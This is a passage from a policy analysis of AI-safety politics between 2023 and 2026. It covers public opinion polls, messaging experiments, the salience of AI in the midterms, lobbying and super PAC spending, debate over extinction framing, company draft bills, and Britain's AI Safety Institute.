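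Leading with extinction can also lose supporters. One reader replied that they thought the risk massively overblown and would not join a movement devoted only to it, but would join one concerned with harms that are plainly visible now. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a message can persuade some people while driving away others who agree with most of the policies, a loss that an average score hides.

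### Trade-offs, petitions and short exposures

Most people will say they want AI to be safe if they don't have to give anything up for it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had respondents weigh safety against innovation. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they prioritized innovation or safety, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

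Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. That works out to about 56% against 44%, a clear preference but not a consensus. The effect appeared in all three fields tested (the workplace, policing and warfare) and in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant.

Richer, better-educated people in managerial or professional jobs leaned less strongly towards safety, which matters for agendas because legislators and the people they usually meet tend to belong to this group. Respondents also interpreted "safety" for themselves, so someone thinking of factory accidents and someone thinking of human extinction could have made the same choice. The proposals included no trade-offs, so the result does not show how much growth or convenience anyone would give up.

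A message that changes people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the first, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. But across issues and strategies, the size of the change in attitudes did not predict the size of the change in behaviour. If the same is true of warnings about AI, campaigners can learn little about who will turn up or sign from Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, or from most other survey results on risk messages.

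Social Change Lab's experiment included a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter of participants signed. That figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than those who read about power stations.

Longer exposure seems to do more, at least for people who choose it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. But the study had no control group, the audience was unusual in starting with a median of 50%, and one of the researchers, Nate Soares, is a leading campaigner against building superintelligence. People who already knew the subject well changed their answers least. That fits an experiment in *Why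 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short pieces on safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

An experiment in which people read for a few minutes can fairly test whether a message can change an answer at all and whether it obviously harms another cause, but it is a poor guide to how long the change lasts. That matters because an issue needs months of attention to get through a legislature. Participants also read only one side, without interruption. Outside the laboratory, a warning about AI competes with other news and with people paid to rebut it, as warnings about climate change did.

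The date of an experiment also matters. By early 2024 Americans had heard a year of warnings about extinction, so five more headlines may have added little, and a message may look weak only because people have already heard it. All of these experiments predate the public warnings of September 2026. People who have since heard Anthropic's own staff describe the danger might respond quite differently to the same 18 messages, but nobody seems to have repeated the test.

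### Stories, facts and state legislators

Legislators are harder to recruit for surveys than the public, but researchers can email them. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed one of six messages, assigned at random, to every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. They describe the experiment in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The emails went out under the name of a non-partisan AI think tank that worked with them. Some legislators got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or an account of competition with China. Others got neutral expert information and a fact sheet, and the control group got only a description of the think tank. Every email included an invitation to a webinar, and the researchers recorded who clicked, registered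 or attended.

Emails containing stories raised legislators' engagement by 30% over the control message, and emails containing expert information did about as well. Emails on ethical and social questions drew as much engagement as those on the economy and geopolitics, among legislators of both parties. This surprised the researchers, because so much official discussion treated AI as a tool of innovation. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to interest legislators in harms that industry would rather not discuss.

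A rise of 30% can be small in absolute terms. If 2% of the control group had clicked, the stories would have raised that to 2.6%. More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to support a bill. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments, run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, that measured legislators' public positions. Expert information had no detectable effect when it came from the lobbyists, but the same information did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. The think tank's reputation may therefore have mattered as much as the Williams story, and the same email might have less effect if an AI company or a campaign group sent it.

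Stories are probably effective on subjects other than AI too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about addiction, sent to policymakers who had already shown interest in the subject. But a story needs a person like Williams to be about. Neither trial tested a message about loss of control or the gradual loss of human influence, so neither shows that legislators would open one. The two parties' similar responses may also not have lasted. Schiff's later *How new issues become polarized* surveys 129 state legislators and studies debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see whether AI policy is becoming partisan.

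In 2021, legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to respond to the emails. That is what one would expect if passing a law satisfies the need to be seen acting and so crowds out further action. But states did not pass laws at random, and legislators who had already worked on AI had less use for an introductory webinar. Well-staffed legislatures, which one would expect to act first, also responded more than others. To separate these explanations, researchers could email legislators about frontier AI shortly before or shortly after their chamber votes on a chatbot bill, randomize the timing, and count who agrees to sponsor legislation.

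## Surveys and votes: what people worry about and what they reward

Far more Americans say they are concerned about AI than rank it as a top issue, so legislators' view of public opinion depends on which measure they use. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). A few months earlier, only 6% of registered voters had put AI among their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

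### How worried Americans are

In late September AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities in both parties said too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

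The warnings from Anthropic's staff that month seem to have persuaded few more people that the technology is moving too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% already thought so in February, even though respondents could answer "not sure" and 16% did. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in early May. The three numbers don't form a trend, because YouGov's panelists sign themselves up, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit theirs at random.

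Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the 1,202 adults who answered, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern, and other wordings produce much lower figures. YouGov asked about technology in general, without naming AI.

| What people said | Share |
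|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% |

The polls also differ in date and method, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the answers are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully say both that they are very concerned and that extinction is unlikely. Members of Congress can quote the 73% to justify acting or the 27% to justify not acting.

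Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, checked how much wording matters by comparing five surveys from 2026. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew got 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the positive group varied widely. In March, 34% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 55% said more harm. When Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52% said more concerned, 9% said more excited and 37% said equally. Strong views were mostly negative in an October Ipsos survey, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely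 good".

The parties may be starting to divide over whether to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Opinion on global warming was also similar across the parties at first and then split. Voters in both parties still largely agree about what government should do about AI.

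People elsewhere are more positive about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People can like AI and still want it regulated. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil and India also leaned towards safety over innovation.

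### Which AI risks people put first

When people don't have to choose between harms, they rate almost all of them as worrying. In YouGov's survey on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Far fewer, 41%, were concerned about the end of the human race. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a similar order from an April Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy, 56% job creation and 42% the national economy.

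In a Quinnipiac poll that made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, 33% is a large share for loss of control, a danger that few people outside the field discussed a few years ago.

Which concern comes first depends partly on the options offered. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. Jobs came first in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but electricity was not one of its six themes. Environmental harms easily beat jobs in the British trial that included them.

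However, Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be to the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the usual argument against slowing down. "Human control" is vague enough that it could appeal both to someone who fears a runaway superintelligence and to someone who wants a person, not a program, to decide their insurance claim. None of the questions covered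 the gradual loss of human influence or the concentration of power, though government surveillance comes closest. The polls therefore give little idea of how many people worry about structural risk.

### How AI ranked in the midterms

The strictest surveys of salience ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 34% of registered voters named the economy in June 2026. Foreign policy, Iran and war came second with a combined 15%, so AI must have ranked lower. In Gallup's long-running monthly version of the question, the share naming advances in technology rarely exceeded about 1% in the years up to 2025.

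Jain's poll asked the same 3,008 voters about extinction and about their priorities, so it can show whether the two are linked. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but left it out of their top two issues. About 2% thought so and did put AI in their top two, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in eighteen. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI. Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since an issue can matter to people without being in their top two.

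By October more voters were thinking about AI, or at least about data centers. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports polls by AP-NORC and Gallup. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covers the exit polls, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports on a spring survey of senior congressional staff.

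| Question | When (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: which three issues will matter most to voters? | Spring | AI and data centres, 6% |
| Voters: top two issues | May–June | AI, 6% |
| Adults: among the most important issues in your vote | 8–12 October | AI, 35% |
| Voters: extremely important to your vote | 1–19 October | Building data centres, 30% |
| Voters: a major factor in your vote | Election day | Data centres, over half |

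A larger share of people name an issue when the question is easier to say yes to. In the AP-NORC poll, people could name as many issues as they liked, and 85% named the economy, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found that the economy ranked first. On election day, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the single most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

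Data centres are a present and local issue, and in September 72% of Americans opposed having one in their community. The business professor Tamilla Triantoro, who works with the Quinnipiac poll, said AI faces "a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In the earlier Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre nearby, but only 23% did if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill.

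It's hard to say how many votes data centres moved. In Ohio, where they were a campaign issue, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed having one locally voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. But Brown also led among independents and people who thought the economy was bad. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed local data centres but still voted Republican.

The staff survey matters because members act on what their offices believe voters want. In spring, the staff's estimate for AI matched voters' own answers, but their estimate for democracy was much less accurate. Only 5% of staff expected voting rights and protecting democracy to be among voters' top three issues, but in November about three in ten voters put the state of democracy first. The questions differ, but not enough to explain the gap. Staff could also fail to notice if voters start to care more about AI.

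### Relief, preparedness and the vote

Voters may not reward the policies they say they want. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential votes between 1988 and 2004. They found that, within counties over time, the president's party gained votes when spending on relief after disasters rose. They found no such gain from spending on preparedness beforehand.

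Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. In those years the government spent around $3 billion a year on relief and around $200 million on preparedness. They argued that voters gave officials a reason to underspend on preparedness. Voters seem to have mostly rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, which fits Wilson's point about concentrated benefits.

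The fifteen-to-one figure is probably too high. In 2005 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for disaster protection saved about four dollars per dollar spent, and in 2019 it estimated six. Preparedness would still be the better use of money at either rate. The finding that voters don't reward preparedness is also less certain than the finding that they reward relief. Preparedness budgets were small and most voters had probably never heard of them, so a modest effect on votes would have been hard to detect.

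Later studies mostly back the finding on relief. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents for severe weather damage, but reacted more strongly to whether the president had granted a governor's request for help. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised its vote share in the flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election three years later. Neither study shows voters rewarding leaders for preventing a disaster.

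Sean Gailmard and John Patty dispute that voters who fail to reward prevention are necessarily myopic. In a formal model published in 2019, they showed that sensible voters might also decline to reward it, because they can't easily tell a necessary project from one meant to benefit a politician's friends. The need for relief after a flood is much easier to see. The distinction matters for AI because voters who only lack information, unlike short-sighted ones, might reward prevention if a body they trusted published test results and near-misses, though few people would read them.

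Disaster spending is also an imperfect guide to AI regulation. Preparedness costs taxpayers money, whereas safety duties on frontier developers would cost the public budget very little, so a legislator needs less of a reward from voters to support them. Some officials also act without expecting a reward from voters. President Bush could not run again when he asked for the bird flu money in 2005.

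### Permission to act

Public opinion on frontier AI looks like what the political scientist V. O. Key called a "permissive consensus", which lets a government act without pressing it to. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When people chose among four options for what AI companies should do, 47% picked slowing down and 30% picked stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

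Public concern was not enough to produce a vote on frontier safety. More than 60% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in February, but in September the House voted on data centres instead. Opposition to a local data centre (72%) was almost as common as concern about human survival (73%). Data centres were a campaign issue and had a remedy that cost the industry little, so this one comparison can't show how much the difference in salience mattered.

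A law can pass without much public concern about the issue. Hardly any voters were asking for the law that phased down HFCs, but manufacturers wanted it. Public pressure probably matters most when organised companies object, because legislators then need a reason to go against them.

Neither party currently has much to gain from raising the subject. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An ambitious candidate might try to claim the issue, but a party strategist would choose to advertise on issues where voters already preferred their side. In autumn 2026, most members of Congress faced little risk with the public whether they voted for safety standards or ignored them, though an AI disaster could quickly make ignoring them risky.

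## Lobbying and campaign records: who promotes and who opposes action

If voters put little pressure on legislators over AI safety, organised groups have more influence over whether the subject comes up. Wilson's scheme predicts that the few companies with a lot to lose will outspend everyone else. American disclosure records only partly support this, because AI companies and their investors have put large sums into both promoting and opposing action.

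### Open letters and private briefings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation, and it asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm.

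The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, followed in May with the one-sentence statement on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The pause would have set their companies' work back six months, while the statement asked for no particular policy. That probably helped it attract so many eminent names, but it also left legislators with no proposed solution.

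Staff at ControlAI, a British non-profit, email members of Parliament, explain the risk of losing control of AI in a short meeting, and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By the group's own count, it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 had signed by that December. The counts come from different dates, so they don't give a success rate. The signatories made up about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the Commons and Lords. Signing commits a member to very little, although campaigners can remind them of it when a bill comes up.

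American advocacy groups come from both the left and the right. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog on the left, tracks corporate money in elections. On the right, the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI. Encode, which began as a youth movement, works on state and federal bills. In July 2025, groups from both sides helped persuade the Senate to vote 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Their reasons included child safety, consumer protection and states' rights as well as catastrophic risk, which may not have been what persuaded most senators.

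### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending each quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review by the government watchdog POGO. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

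The developers account for much of the growth. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google's spending stayed at about $6.5 million and Microsoft's at about $5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

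These sums are modest compared with past spending on climate lobbying. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) counted about $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 from 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations, on all subjects. In the years around the cap-and-trade bill, companies that relied on fossil fuels spent an average of about $50 million a quarter lobbying Congress on climate change.

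Lobbying reports list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but companies don't have to state their position or divide the money between subjects. Anthropic's $3.53 million could have gone toward asking for safety tests, arguing about chip exports or defending its government contracts. Adding up the totals and calling the result spending against regulation is therefore a mistake. Steinhauser came close to making it when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", a claim that election filings show is false.

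### The super PACs of 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't give money to candidates. Two super PAC networks backed opposing AI policies in the midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

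| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, which funds an associated non-profit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Primary in New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
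| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Anthropic's role is hard to classify. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the company's $20 million pledge to Public First in February as backing congressional candidates. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to the associated non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, since a network with its policy work already funded can raise other money for campaigns.

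Sledge's analysis of federal filings found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores alone. Stan's figures for that race add up to slightly more. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. He lost, although more AI money was spent for him than against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by removing Bores. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

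Both networks then pulled back. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and to AI in general, and the networks' behaviour fits that explanation. A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, commissioned by a rival super PAC that wants tougher regulation, found about three-quarters less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC.

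Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

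Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to voter anger about data centres. But in a good year for Democrats, many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, so the results don't show that AI money loses candidates votes.

### What spending cannot prove

Win rates are a poor measure of influence because a super PAC can choose easy races. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs. In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its win rate would have been 80% even if it had lost all 18.

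A network can also have influence without winning. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of what it might spend against them. If a legislator heard about Leading the Future's $100 million in 2025 and dropped a frontier safety bill, no filing would record the decision. Crenson thought US Steel's reputation worked this way in Gary. But a network that loses expensive races may frighten fewer legislators next time.

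Cause and effect are also hard to separate because companies lobby more when they expect regulation. The spending that POGO found rose in the same summer that AI incidents and insiders' warnings made federal rules more likely. If Congress then passes nothing, lobbying may have stopped the rules, or Congress might have passed nothing anyway. The experiments in which lobbyists' information had no detectable effect on state legislators are another reason to be cautious about attributing the outcome to lobbying.

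Some records are also incomplete. According to Sledge's analysis, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies, which then bought advertising and other services. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that this hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The Federal Election Commission did not have enough members to rule on the complaint. Lobbying reports and election filings also leave out much of what safety campaigners do, because they don't cover fellowships for congressional staff, grants to think tanks or most of the advocacy groups' meetings.

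### Did talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think AI companies warn that their technology could kill everyone because they want to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems. Tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research into present harm, whereas AI executives, he argues, talk about future catastrophe. In his view, this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology. European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes when the pause letter appeared. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised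 American companies' voluntary rules.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied to the pause letter within days. They said AI's harms were already happening and resulted from choices companies were making.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a second AlgorithmWatch paper, Müller and Spielkamp explain how the industry could benefit from concern about extinction without planning to. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because the company goes on making money if people keep control of advanced AI, and profits no longer matter if they lose it. Worrying about the risk does cost a company nothing now, but compulsory tests or a power to halt a release would cost a developer money immediately. The useful evidence is therefore how companies respond when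 someone proposes such a rule.

Defenders of the safety movement point out that many companies fought binding safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from very large AI models, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. This conflict shows that safety groups were not simply working for the industry. It is weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because a company that used talk of extinction as a distraction would also oppose binding rules.

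Leading the Future's donors are harder to explain for critics who say that extinction talk protects the AI industry. Andreessen publicly dismissed fears of extinction in 2023, and in 2026 his network spent millions to defeat a legislator known for a frontier safety law. If the critics are right, one of the industry's richest investors paid to fight people who had taken that talk seriously. The critics could fairly reply that the industry is not one actor, but they would then need to say which companies gained.

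The counts of state laws don't show much diversion of attention to frontier safety either. When protections against algorithmic discrimination lost ground in 2026, the growing subject was chatbots.

Müller and Spielkamp also point to staffing. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024. The placement gave the movement access, but Heinrich would probably have been chosen to lead the forums anyway, because he had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

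The diversion claim fits 2023 best, when executives signed a warning about extinction and offered voluntary commitments. Musk is the clearest case, because he signed the pause letter the same month he registered a new AI company. The claim fits 2026 less well, when two leading developers were asking for binding rules, though on terms that suited them.

### Companies as policy entrepreneurs

Developers know the technology better than legislators do, have proposals ready and can afford to keep presenting them, all of which Kingdon associated with policy entrepreneurs. But unlike ordinary policy entrepreneurs, developers would also have to comply with the policies they propose.

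On 9 September 2026 OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said a jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor. The chatbot bill dealt with present harm to children, so OpenAI's support for it is some evidence against the claim that companies discuss catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms.

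Lehane wanted the federal rules to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. That would spare small companies an unnecessary burden and also bind OpenAI's closest competitors. American CFC makers had similar reasons for preferring a treaty to rules that bound them alone.

OpenAI's support for state laws is in tension with its president's donations. Lehane lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws the company has supported, but Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, the network that spent over $8.1 million against the act's co-author. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that he gave in a personal capacity, that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future, and that it has never donated to a super PAC. Even if this is all accurate, a legislator would still have reason to consider the donations when deciding whether to trust the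 company's support.

Anthropic has promoted safety rules for longer, but its leaked draft bill is harder to classify as promoting or opposing action. In June the company told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, American Bazaar (2026) reported. On 16 October *Politico* published a bill the company had been circulating to a few congressional offices. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would examine frontier models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape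 from its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026) sets out objections to the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Evaluators would need no licence and would meet no federal standard, and the laboratories could pay them, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. To stop a model, the department would have to convince a federal court, which would give the department's judgement no special weight. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The bill would also override the main state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

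Because the power applies only to "imminent" danger, a government that expected a series of models to become uncontrollable over five years could not use it until the danger was close, and could never use it against a gradual loss of human influence. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than its main rival in the House on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

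Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's June proposals as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a bill in circulation becomes a starting point for negotiation, so a weak one lowers what legislators think they need to ask for. That is plausible, especially when the company has a reputation for caution, because a member of Congress could vote for Anthropic's version and say that the industry's strictest company had approved it.

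But the draft would have required outside evaluation of Anthropic, which no federal law did. The evidence fits a company that wants some binding rules but fears giving the government power over it. Legislators may find such a company harder to deal with than a plain opponent, because they need its expertise to write the law. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. It is unclear from the one-line report whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

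## Case studies: catastrophic-risk rules in Britain, the EU and the US states, 2023 to 2026

While companies lobbied over federal rules that Congress had yet to pass, other governments acted on catastrophic AI risk. Britain set up a testing institute but passed no law. The European Union (EU) added duties for the most powerful models to a law it was already writing, and California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws. The cases differ in what opened the policy window, how officials described the risk, and how much they gave up to get something enacted.

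### Britain: an institute without a law

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator and no new AI law. Eight months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, where Britain, 27 other countries and the EU signed a declaration. According to the UK government's announcement, they agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control.

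No AI disaster had happened in between. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change to a perceived crisis after the release of ChatGPT and its rivals, framed as a threat to all of humanity. The dates fit reasonably well. The pause letter came out a week before the white paper, and the extinction statement followed in May, days after Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But in April the government had already announced £100 million for an expert taskforce, partly to build up British AI, and Sunak wanted a field in which Britain could lead. The summit's subject came from fear of extinction, but Britain probably hosted it out of national ambition.

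The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to demand models and tested those that companies agreed to share. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute's original remit ranged from social harms to loss of control, according to eWeek.

Two researchers thought the early debate was too narrow. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* (2025) studies the Bletchley summit alongside initiatives by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy countries. In an abstract for ECPR, a political science association, she argues that these initiatives concentrated on risks and neglected the technology's purpose and how the public might shape it. Cheung's *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) describes a slower harm, in which AI programs gradually replace people in the online spaces where a society talks and learns. The Bletchley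 signatories had instead singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government did not publish a bill. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left bias and freedom of speech to other programmes. He also wrote that danger might come from the models themselves, so loss of control stayed within the institute's remit.

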